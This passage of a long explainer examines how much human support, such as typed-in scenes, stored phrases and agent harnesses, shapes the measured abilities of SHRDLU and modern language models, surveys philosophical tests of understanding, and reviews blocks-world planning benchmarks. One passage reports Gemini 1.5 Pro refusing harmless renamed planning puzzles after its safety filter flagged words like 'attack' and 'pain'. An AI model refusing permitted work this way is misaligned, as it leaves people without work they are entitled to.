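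SHRDLU's share of the work varied among the special cases in Winograd's notes. The program detected that "on top of" was ambiguous, but the choices it printed, "directly on the surface" and "anywhere on top of", were phrases that Winograd had put in the dictionary entry for "on". It also searched its record before rejecting the question about the dropped block, but Winograd had anticipated questions of this type and written the reply. "Thank you", the last line of the dialogue, involved no search. Winograd had added it as an idiom without needing to change the grammar, so the answer "You're welcome!" is not evidence of what the program could do.

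McCarthy's note *Problems with the Blocks World* begins with a robot that joins a group of people to build a house, sharing the investment, the work and the proceeds. The robot needs wishes of its own, such as to spend no more than six months on the job. McCarthy then set out to simplify the problem step by step until he reached the one that programs had solved. SHRDLU's builders had made all these simplifications before the first command, so the dialogue doesn't show them.

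### Taking one support away

Almost everything in a program comes from its programmer, so it makes no sense to discount all of it. SHRDLU, for instance, interpreted "it" by scoring each candidate with numbers that Winograd chose and called "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful". The topic of the previous sentence got an extra 200 points. This is legitimate engineering, because the same numbers apply to sentences that Winograd never thought of. Human help changes what we can conclude from a success when that help does part of the job we are crediting to the machine.

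One can find out how much a support contributes by removing or altering it, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how far performance falls. A few thought experiments show how this would work with SHRDLU:

- Replace the stored paraphrases of "on top of" with nonsense. The program would still notice the ambiguity, and a user who typed 1 or 2 would still get an answer.
- Delete the idiom "thank you". The program would lose one reply and nothing else.
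- Put a real table in front of the arm and enter one red block as green. If that were the only big red block, the program could not carry out the first command of the dialogue, though anyone in the room could see the block.
- Let the magnet fail one time in ten. The program said that it had touched four objects while building its stack of three, so about a third of such attempts would go wrong. It would print "OK" anyway, and later explain how it had built a stack that was not there.

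A large fall in performance when human support is removed shows that the machine depended on the support, but doesn't make the support illegitimate. Whether the dependence matters depends on what is being claimed. Winograd built SHRDLU to study language and needed a scene to talk about, so he could reasonably type one in. But if someone showed a film of SHRDLU as evidence that a robot could tidy a table, the person who typed in the scene would have done much of what the film was supposed to show the robot doing.

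Anyone who runs such a test should first repeat it with nothing changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment that changed only a language model's strategy for choosing actions. GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 tasks with its best strategy and 6 with its worst. But when the researchers reran a Claude Sonnet model under identical conditions, its score rose from 11 to 13. Since a score can shift by two tasks by chance, GPT-4o's four-task gap is much weaker evidence of the strategy's effect than it first appears.

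### One model in different software

Language models now do long tasks as *agents*, working in steps and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model only produces text. Other software, called a *harness* or agent scaffold, selects what goes into the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and determines when to stop.

A harness can contain many of the supports that SHRDLU had. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's message, may include an instruction to ask a question whenever an order is ambiguous. If the model then asks which pyramid the user means, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Tool definitions list the available actions and what each is for. A robot's builders may add a library of ready-made skills, so that the model only has to choose "open drawer"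 without working out how to open one. Some builders pass the scene to the model as text, as Hesse did when he gave GPT models SHRDLU's world with three ready-made actions.

The effect of retries is easier to measure. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models in four harnesses, with four attempts at every task. In the OpenCode harness, the model MiniMax M3 solved an average of 63 percent of a set of software problems per attempt, but it solved 82 percent at least once in four attempts. A harness that retries can gain some of those 19 percentage points, but only if someone or something can tell which attempt worked.

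The main purpose of the study was to compare the harnesses. The table gives some of the average scores, out of 100.

| Model and tasks | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7, office work over several days (ClawMark) | 59 | 70 | 12 | 12 |
| MiniMax M3, planning with very long inputs (LOCA-Bench) | 24 | 21 | 13 | 87 |
| MiniMax M3, software problems (SWE-bench-45) | 31 | 63 | 52 | 31 |
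| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, software problems (SWE-bench-45) | 31 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| MiniMax M3, customer services (VitaBench) | 51 | 49 | 49 | 45 |

On the software problems, MiniMax is far ahead of DeepSeek in OpenCode but behind it in Codex CLI. The harness made little difference to MiniMax on the customer-service tasks, so the harness's effect depends on the task as well as the model.

Kimi's score of 12 in Codex CLI is hard to explain, since the same model scored 70 in other software. It finished every attempt normally, so the software had not crashed. The researchers checked whether Kimi had decided on an action and then failed to issue it. This happened in 40.5 percent of attempts in Pi CLI, about 7 percent in Codex CLI and none in the other two harnesses. These lapses can't account for a gap of nearly 60 points, because within each of the two affected harnesses, attempts with a lapse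 scored less than 1.3 points below the rest. Even without an explanation, the gap shows that 12 is a poor measure of Kimi's ability at such work.

OpenCode may not have supplied the other 58 points, because a harness can also hinder a model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which success rose from 80 to 100 percent after engineers cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two. A difference in scores between two harnesses shows that the score depends on more than the model, but finding out which piece of software helped or hindered requires changing the pieces one at a time.

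Zhang, Xu and their colleagues partly measured how much the harness contributes to a model's performance. They built three increasingly elaborate harnesses and ran three models in each on 100 software problems, twice. The first harness had no retries or checks. The second shortened what the model had to read and retried failed tool calls, and the third also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. From the first harness to the third, GLM-5.1's score rose from 52.5 to 65.5 percent, GPT-5.4's from 55 to 63.5 and Kimi K2.6's from 52 to 60.5. Within any one harness, the models were at most five points apart. GPT-5.4 came first in the first harness, Kimi in the second by one attempt in 200, and GLM-5.1 in the third.

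In the study's calculation, harnesses accounted for nearly eight times as much variance as models. The ratio is high in large part because the study used models with similar scores and deliberately unequal harnesses. With one weak model in the group, it would have been much lower. The rise of 8.5 to 13 points is the more useful result, and is large enough to reverse many published rankings.

A model that does equally well in several harnesses may still depend on what they provide. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, tested models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92 percent of tasks in Claude Code, made by the company that trained it, and on 70 percent in Codex. GLM-5.1 stayed between 78 and 79 percent in all four, and the researchers inferred that its skill carries over well from one harness to another. Yet GLM-5.1 gained more than either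 of the other two models when Zhang, Xu and colleagues moved it from a bare harness to a full one. The results probably differ because the four harnesses in *PolyWorkBench* are all finished products with many supports in common. Switching between them shows whether a model depends on a particular product, but not how much it depends on the supports they share.

### What builders now disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues complain that a published score usually names the model but not the harness, the software it runs in. Their example is Grok 4, which solved 58.6 percent of the problems in one benchmark with a harness called SWE-agent and 72 to 75 percent with software from xAI, Grok's maker. Both figures may be honest, but readers who see one beside another company's score can't tell what they are comparing.

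Some people who run benchmarks have started to deal with this by putting every model in the same harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a harness with public code and no prompts or retry rules written for particular models. It avoids commercial harnesses because they change with every release, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. A common harness may still suit one company's models better than another's, so *Claw-Eval* also counted how often its harness rejected each model's tool calls. The harness rejected 3.3 percent overall, and three models from other companies had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

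Some benchmarks, such as PolyWorkBench, publish a score for every pairing of model and harness, which is more informative but more expensive. Testing every model in the same harness gives a clean comparison, but only for that harness. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41 and 45.9 percent in the standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of those scores, and it reached 55.4 percent in Claude Code.

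Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with each score. It would list details such as the tools, the step limit, the retry rules, what the harness keeps in memory, and the points at which a person must approve an action. Winograd's notes on his dialogue served a similar purpose for SHRDLU. From either, a reader can learn that a support exists but not how much of the performance depends on it. To measure that, Zhang and Xu's team recommends running at least two models in at least two harnesses on the same tasks.

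### Judging the whole system

One can object that it is unfair to subtract the help a model receives, and that we should judge the whole system instead. Accountants use spreadsheets and surgeons have teams, and nobody thinks less of them for it. On this view, someone who wants software repaired cares whether the agent repairs it and has no reason to ask what the model would have done alone.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found strong statistical support for part of this view. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, and asked how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation under different conditions. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models, it works out as

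reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

where *t* is the number of tasks and *h* the number of harnesses. *M* is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, *H* the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses, and *E* everything left over. More tasks shrink the terms with *T* and *E*, but leave *H*/*h* untouched. If *H* is as large as *M* and the evaluation used two harnesses, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, even with a million tasks.

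Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, and unlimited similar tasks would have added at most 0.097. The figures for models are rough because most of the nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all the runs included only two harnesses. But the difference is large, so existing tests support claims about systems much better than claims about models.

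Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that people use a model together with its harness. They object only to reading the system's score as a ranking of models. The claim "Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 55.4 percent of these problems" is sound. Without the words "in Claude Code", it would attribute to the model alone a score that the test measured for the model and harness together.

The comparison between machines and people also depends on whether the help each relies on is available at the next job. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet can take it to a new client. SHRDLU needed someone to type in the scene before it could work at a new table, so a fair description of the whole system would include that person. The same is true of a household robot that performs well after an engineer has typed in the position of every cup. The buyer gets the arm and the software but not the engineer, and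 so has to locate the cups some other way.

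## What would count as understanding a command?

Suppose a household robot finds the cups with its own camera and brings the right one every time, without an engineer's help. Two people who watched it all week could agree on what it had done but still disagree about whether it understands "bring me the blue cup", because they have different standards for understanding. Philosophers and programmers have proposed several such standards, some with SHRDLU in mind.

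### Doing it or trying to

In his 1974 lectures, Winograd gives an everyday standard by which you have understood a request if you "do it or try to do it". Trying counts because a person can understand an order and still fail to carry it out, as when a waiter drops the soup. In SHRDLU's dialogue, the user types "stack up two pyramids", and the program answers "I can't". Winograd notes that the robot tried and failed, so by his standard it understood the order.

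An observer can't always tell what a machine was trying to do. If a gripper closes on empty air beside a red block, the robot may have been reaching for the red block or for the nearest one, and only more trials would show which. Refusals also pose a problem for this standard. A language model that declines to write a threatening letter has neither written it nor tried to, yet the model seems to have understood the request, unless it only reacted to a keyword.

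In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition allows for refusals, since a person who is paralysed or playing dumb still has the capacity. The capacity must also extend to remarks that nobody happened to make, so a good dialogue is only weak evidence of it. SHRDLU clearly lacked it, since the program could not handle the word "trade". Today's language models come much closer to having it.

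### Meanings as procedures

William Woods and Winograd built their programs around *procedural semantics*, the more specific idea that knowing a word's meaning is having a procedure for using it, such as a way to pick out cubes or carry out a grasp. When a geologist asked Woods's LUNAR how many breccias (a type of rock) contained olivine, the system turned the question into a request that a retrieval program could run on the table of samples. Under this view, that request is what the question means. SHRDLU meets this standard for "cube", but ELIZA doesn't meet it for "mother" because it can only respond to the word with a stock reply.

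Procedural semantics appeals to programmers because they can write a meaning down, run it and correct it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory in a 1978 paper, "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, listed the paper among Fodor's many campaigns and said it was aimed at AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor objected that a computer's procedures connect symbols only to other symbols. SHRDLU turns "red" into a goal containing the symbol RED, and the goal succeeds if the store contains a matching statement. In the same way, someone with good enough tables could translate Latin into German without understanding either language.

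Fodor discussed SHRDLU in a 1980 essay that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He pointed out that SHRDLU's blocks do not exist and that the programmer has arranged the machine's memory to hold whatever it would hold if they did, so "all its beliefs are false". He called SHRDLU "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Fodor also explained that a camera would make no difference to the computation, because the program works only on the symbols it receives. It would process them the same way whether they came from accurate sensors or from a typewriter controlled by a demon bent on deceiving it. SHRDLU's description of the scene came from Winograd, who typed it in with no intent to deceive.

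This is less damaging to SHRDLU than it sounds. One can reply that the program's statements are about the simulated blocks on the screen, and are true of them. Fodor used SHRDLU to illustrate how psychologists should study human thought, which he also took to be computation on symbols, without access to whether they are true. If he was right, SHRDLU's user is in the same position, and the difference between them must lie in how their symbols came to be connected to things in the world. The user learned "red" by seeing red things, whereas SHRDLU got the word from Winograd. A language model learned it mostly from people's writing, though many current models have also learned from pictures.

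### A man in a room

The best-known argument that programs do not understand comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle discussed story programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of these programs and applied equally to SHRDLU, ELIZA and any other computer simulation of the mind.

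Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols out. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are the answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

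Searle attacked the claim, which he called *strong AI*, that the right program is enough by itself to produce understanding. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

The *systems reply* accepts that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would then contain the whole system but still understand nothing. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a process inside a person can do things that the person can't. Searle expected this objection, and wrote that if input, output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. But a defender of the systems reply can also require the ability to answer questions, which a stomach lacks.

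The *robot reply* proposes connecting the computer to a camera and motors. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know either of these things.

Suppose he works through SHRDLU's rules in this way, someone orders the robot in Chinese to pick up a red block, and the arm picks it up. By Winograd's standard, the robot understood the order because it did what it was told, but by Searle's, nothing in the robot understood it.

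Searle's argument also applies to a language model, but the room is harder to imagine. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one short word. At one per second, the man would take more than 6,000 years. Searle never claimed that speed mattered, so the man's slowness doesn't refute him. But when Searle called it "quite obvious" that the man understands nothing, he was picturing someone with a rule book and some paper. It is less clear that we should trust that intuition when nobody could follow the calculation.

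Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even "irresistible", to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would drop the idea when we learned that a program accounted for everything it did.

### Answers from a table

Block also thought that how a machine works inside matters, but for a different reason. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It responds sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition of intelligence as the capacity to do so. Block concluded that the definition was wrong, because the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

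Block compared the table machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence that he is any good at chess. Similarly, if the table machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. But Block thought that if programmers build in general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence is the machine's own.

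TWDEMO, which replays SHRDLU's dialogue, is a version of Block's machine that stores only one conversation. Its replies to the published questions match SHRDLU's, but SHRDLU found most of its answers by searching the scene. By Block's reasoning, SHRDLU deserves more credit for saying which blocks were in the box than TWDEMO does for printing the same words.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's table. Block himself calculated that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a definition.

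Dennett was more interested in tests that people could carry out, and argued that no such table could pass open questioning. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the questioner has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, and the table stores one reply for each possible conversation so far. It needs a million replies for the second turn and a billion for the third. By the twenty-seventh turn it needs 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

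The same calculation shows that a language model can't be a table of whole conversations. If its training text contained ten trillion words, all arranged as ten-word replies, the table would run out before the fifth turn. The model could still have memorised the answer to a well-known question, or a standard way of answering that type of question. Long, unplanned questioning therefore gives good evidence against a stored script, but weaker evidence about whether any single answer was memorised.

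*Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the table machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to appeal to its inner workings. One might, for example, ask it about this morning's news. Block had considered such a question and answered that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years.

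People can often look inside a machine as well as question it. In 1974 Winograd described looking inside as the main test of MARGIE, a program by Schank's students that took in sentences and drew conclusions from them. Told that John gave Mary some aspirin, it might conclude that Mary was sick. A sentence had no single correct output to check, so a computer scientist examined the structures the program had built and decided whether they reflected a correct understanding. Someone could also test the program later with questions or tasks.

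### Is there water in the refrigerator?

By 1986 Winograd had come to think that understanding required much more than a suitable response. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he and Fernando Flores imagined someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes and, when asked where, says it is in the cells of the eggplant. His answer is true, and he knows what "water" and "refrigerator" mean, but he has missed the point of the question, since the person asking is presumably thirsty.

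Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* quotes a passage from the book that makes the same point with the question "Can pigs have wings?" An analytic philosopher might wonder whether genetic engineers could produce such an animal, and whether it would still be a pig. Winograd and Flores thought that anyone who asked the question seriously would have a reason, and that a good answer would have to be relevant to that reason. On this view, listeners understand a request only if they share enough of the speaker's purposes and background to see what would satisfy it.

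Winograd gave SHRDLU a few rules for guessing what a user wanted. When asked whether a cube was supported, it answered, "Yes, by the table", because some of these were rules of thumb about what else a questioner might want to know. It also treated "will you please stack up both of the red blocks" as an order, though grammatically it is a question. But the rules covered only the purposes Winograd had thought of, and SHRDLU could carry out the order without any information about why the user wanted a stack.

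McCarthy (1986), in *Winograd's vagueness*, complained that the book presented hardly any of its attack on the approach he favoured. But he especially liked the question about water, and admitted that some of the book's examples were a problem for how AI researchers had represented knowledge. He thought the solution was a more elaborate logic, perhaps with a formal treatment of context.

Language models now answer many questions like this sensibly without any such logic. The Universe of Discourse calls Claude's reply to the squirt-gun offer one level better than Haugeland had asked for, because Claude saw that the trade made no sense and suggested a way around the problem. Claude had apparently worked out what the user could reasonably want.

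Whether that is enough depends on what "sharing" a purpose means. If it means identifying the purpose and acting on it, we can test for it by asking whether there is water in the refrigerator, once for a thirsty guest and once for someone worried about damp. If it means having needs of one's own, such as thirst, no language model qualifies, however well it answers.

### Understanding by degrees

People usually talk about understanding as a matter of degree, though all of these standards seem to call for a yes or a no. Readers who commented on *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* talked about SHRDLU this way. One wrote that it "really did understand its tiny world of logical blocks". Another said that understanding is just having an accurate model of the world, and that SHRDLU had one of its own world, but nobody could scale it up. He added that this was "just definitions".

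SHRDLU's handling of pyramids suggests that its understanding of even its tiny world was patchy. It could find a pyramid, pick one up and put one in a box. It could not say whether one pyramid can support another, yet when the user next told it to stack two pyramids, it gave up. Its procedures for moving blocks were enough for it to reject the order correctly, but Winograd explained that the program could not examine its own procedures. The part that answered questions could not use the information in the part that moved blocks. A child who had just failed to balance one pyramid on another could answer the question.

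Claude did better with pyramids in The Universe of Discourse's conversation. Asked to put a blue block on a red pyramid, it refused because the block was much larger and the pyramid had a pointed top, so the block would fall off. No separate program was simulating the blocks, so the author inferred that Claude's own model must include something about pyramids and physics. The inference is reasonable, but people have often written about pointed things and falling objects, and one good answer doesn't show how far the knowledge extends. Because the conversation had no real or simulated table, Claude could also "put" a block somewhere just by saying so, which makes it hard to apply Winograd's standard of doing what one is asked.

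In her 2021 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, Melanie Mitchell argued that a machine exposed only to language could not come to understand it. She discussed test sentences modelled on Winograd's example of the councilmen and the women. In one pair, a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster or because "it" was going slower. Language models had scored about 97 percent on one set of such sentences, roughly the same as people. Mitchell pointed out that a model could get the sports car right just by learning that "sports car" and "fast" often appear together. When researchers required models to get both sentences of a pair right, the models did much worse than people.

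That was a good reason to doubt the 97 percent. It doesn't establish her general claim, because a weakness in 2021 models could come from too little training as easily as from a lack of contact with the world. Claude's answer about the pyramid is slight evidence against that claim. In 2023 Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate and cited a survey of 480 language researchers, who split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be different kinds of understanding, with different strengths. In that case, people and models don't belong on a single scale.

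*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) found gaps that look rather like SHRDLU's. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own line did not rhyme. People who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it. Newer models may well complete the poem correctly.

Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood stories in English well, in French less well and in German less still. But he insisted that a computer's understanding "is zero". Someone who thinks computers can also understand to some degree can describe what SHRDLU could and couldn't do with a pyramid without contradicting him, as long as neither insists on their own definition of "understand".

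### What a test could settle

*Turing's Brainchild* compares a behavioural test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces a delicate judgement with a result that nobody can dispute. People on every side of these arguments could agree on whether a robot's action changes when the command changes, how often the robot succeeds with unfamiliar wordings and scenes, and whether it acts on a purpose the speaker left unstated. If the questions were open and unpublished, people could also agree that the machine was not looking up its answers in a table.

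Other disagreements need evidence about how a machine works or how it was trained. Block allowed that his table might match a person's behaviour perfectly, so more questions would not reveal it, but anyone who opened the machine would find it. To learn how a robot's word "red" is connected to red things, researchers would have to study its camera and its training as well as its answers.

Neither kind of investigation would answer Searle's objection. He granted that the man's answers were perfect, and he knew exactly how the man produced them. He thought that understanding depended on causal powers of the brain that no program has by itself, and he left the question of what else might have them to science. Even if the household robot brought the blue cup every day for years and its owner read every line of its program, neither fact would count against Searle's view.

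## How do current language models fare in the blocks world?

We can measure how a language model responds to commands without settling Searle's objection, and SHRDLU's own dialogue is an obvious first test. In December 2025, Hesse gave the inputs from that dialogue to three GPT models, along with a written list of the objects on the table and SHRDLU's three basic actions. GPT-5 Pro scored 38 points out of 41, GPT-5.1 scored 32, and GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, scored 13.

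GPT-5 Pro took nearly five and a half hours, about eight minutes per point, and cost $95. SHRDLU took at most 20 seconds per sentence, but Winograd had spent about two years writing it. Hesse only had to write a prompt and connect the model to the three actions.

Even from a single run, a score of 38 is good evidence that GPT-5 Pro can follow this kind of conversation. However, people have been reprinting the dialogue for fifty years, so the model's training text very probably included SHRDLU's answers. Memory is still unlikely to explain the whole score, because the model also had to move the blocks. Hesse notes that they could end up in different places from SHRDLU's, so a memorised answer about their positions could be wrong.

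A paper published the same month seems to point the other way. Zhao and Macbeth (2025) showed GPT-4 the text of conversations between SHRDLU and a user, then asked where objects were at the end. GPT-4 did well on basic questions but struggled to keep track of objects, and its accuracy fell as low as 16 percent in some conditions with longer conversations. They concluded that GPT-4 appeared to be "no match for SHRDLU".

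This result concerns GPT-4, an old model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and that answers without working through the problem first. The *reasoning models* that followed, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and can note where every block is after each move. Hesse's GPT-5 models are reasoning models.

The comparison with SHRDLU is also uneven, because SHRDLU stored the blocks' positions, while GPT-4 had to reconstruct the scene from the text.

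### The same problem in three vocabularies

Most research on language models in the blocks world tests planning instead of conversation. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced the best-known set of tests in *PlanBench* (2022). In its main task, a model receives the starting arrangement of some blocks, the rules for moving them and a goal, and must list moves that reach the goal. A program then checks the list.

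The rules allow the hand to pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top.

A variant called Mystery Blocksworld uses different words for the same problems. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A block on another block "craves" it. A third version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

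Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print one small problem in all three versions. In plain words, a blue block is on an orange block, a red and a yellow block stand on the table, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. The solution takes four moves:

| Move | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
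| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

Most people can solve the plain version at a glance. The misleading version takes longer, but a person can solve it without realising that it is about blocks. The goal is "c craves b", which only "overcome" can produce. "Overcome c from b" requires "pain c" and "province b". "Attack c" produces "pain c" but requires "province c", which is missing at the start. "Feast b from c" supplies "province c" but removes "province b" and "harmony", which "attack" also requires. "Succumb b" restores both, so the order must be feast, succumb, attack, overcome.

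These versions apply McDermott's renaming test to a problem instead of a program. The change doesn't affect a *classical planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions using only the stated rules. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

### What the new words did to the scores

PlanBench's standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in September 2024 that GPT-4 solved 210 of them in plain words and one when misleading words replaced the plain ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the older kind of model, solved 376 in plain words and five in misleading words. The reasoning model o1-preview did far better, solving 587 in plain words, 317 in misleading words and 224 when random strings replaced the words.

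If the older models had been working from the rules, the new words should not have mattered so much. They had probably learned how people write about stacking blocks, which helped them only when the problem looked familiar. GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent of the problems when the researchers gave it a full dictionary from the strange words back to blocks and hands, so not knowing the code does not seem to explain the gap. Language models of that time were good at translating, so a model that could plan in one vocabulary should have gained much more from the dictionary.

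Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems, and its safety filter gave them a medium probability of being dangerous content, presumably because of misleading words such as "attack" and "pain".

The reasoning model o1-preview was still brittle in 2024. It solved only about 24 percent of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and were stated in plain words. Researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by changing their goals, for example by asking for block c on d and d on c at once. The model recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54.

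### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became large enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the blocks puzzle, the model had to merge two stacks into one in a set order, with one empty space to work in. With four blocks, A and B start in one stack and C and D in another, and the goal is a single stack of D, B, C and A from the bottom up. This can be done in seven moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44 percent of the four-block puzzles and almost none of those with thirty.

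On all four puzzles, accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. As the models approached that point, they began to write less working, though they had plenty of room to write more. The researchers saw this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault and made a different objection to each of three puzzles.

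The clearest error was in the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every failure to solve it against the models. They later dropped those cases, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but did badly with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

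The second objection was about output limits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Lawsen argued that models knew the method but stopped writing because the answer was long. When asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, they usually got it right, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

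The length of the answers does not explain most of these failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for twelve disks, but most of them collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Lawsen showed that the models knew a method, but in 2025 they were poor at the separate skill of carrying one out for hundreds of steps without error.

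The third objection concerned the blocks puzzle. Lawsen said its prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, although the checking program accepted any sequence that worked. On an ordinary table, it is easy to reach any arrangement by taking every stack apart and rebuilding, but much harder to find the shortest way. A model that followed the instruction might have wasted effort looking for it. This is a fair criticism of the prompt, but Apple's puzzle allowed only three stacks, which left no room to spread the blocks out, so it would have been awkward even without the word "minimum". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not repeat the blocks puzzle, so it is hard to say how much that word hurt the models' performance.

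Results like these go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, three leading models solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of the first 50 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27. Output limits still affect such scores, as 14 of Claude's 23 failures came when it reached its limit.

### Hundreds of blocks

Five blocks are now too few to test the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote new problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps. They also posed each problem a second time with its names replaced by random strings. The table shows how many of 45 blocks-world problems each system solved.

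| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best classical planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 29 | 29 |

The two newest models beat the best classical planner, which had half an hour for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random names than with normal ones.

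The models' working partly explains how they did it. The Gemini models often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, so even 477 blocks need no more than 1,908, and there are no combinations to search. McCarthy had this sort of shortcut in mind in his reply to Lighthill. A classical planner is given only the rules, so it must search, although on small problems it is far cheaper and faster.

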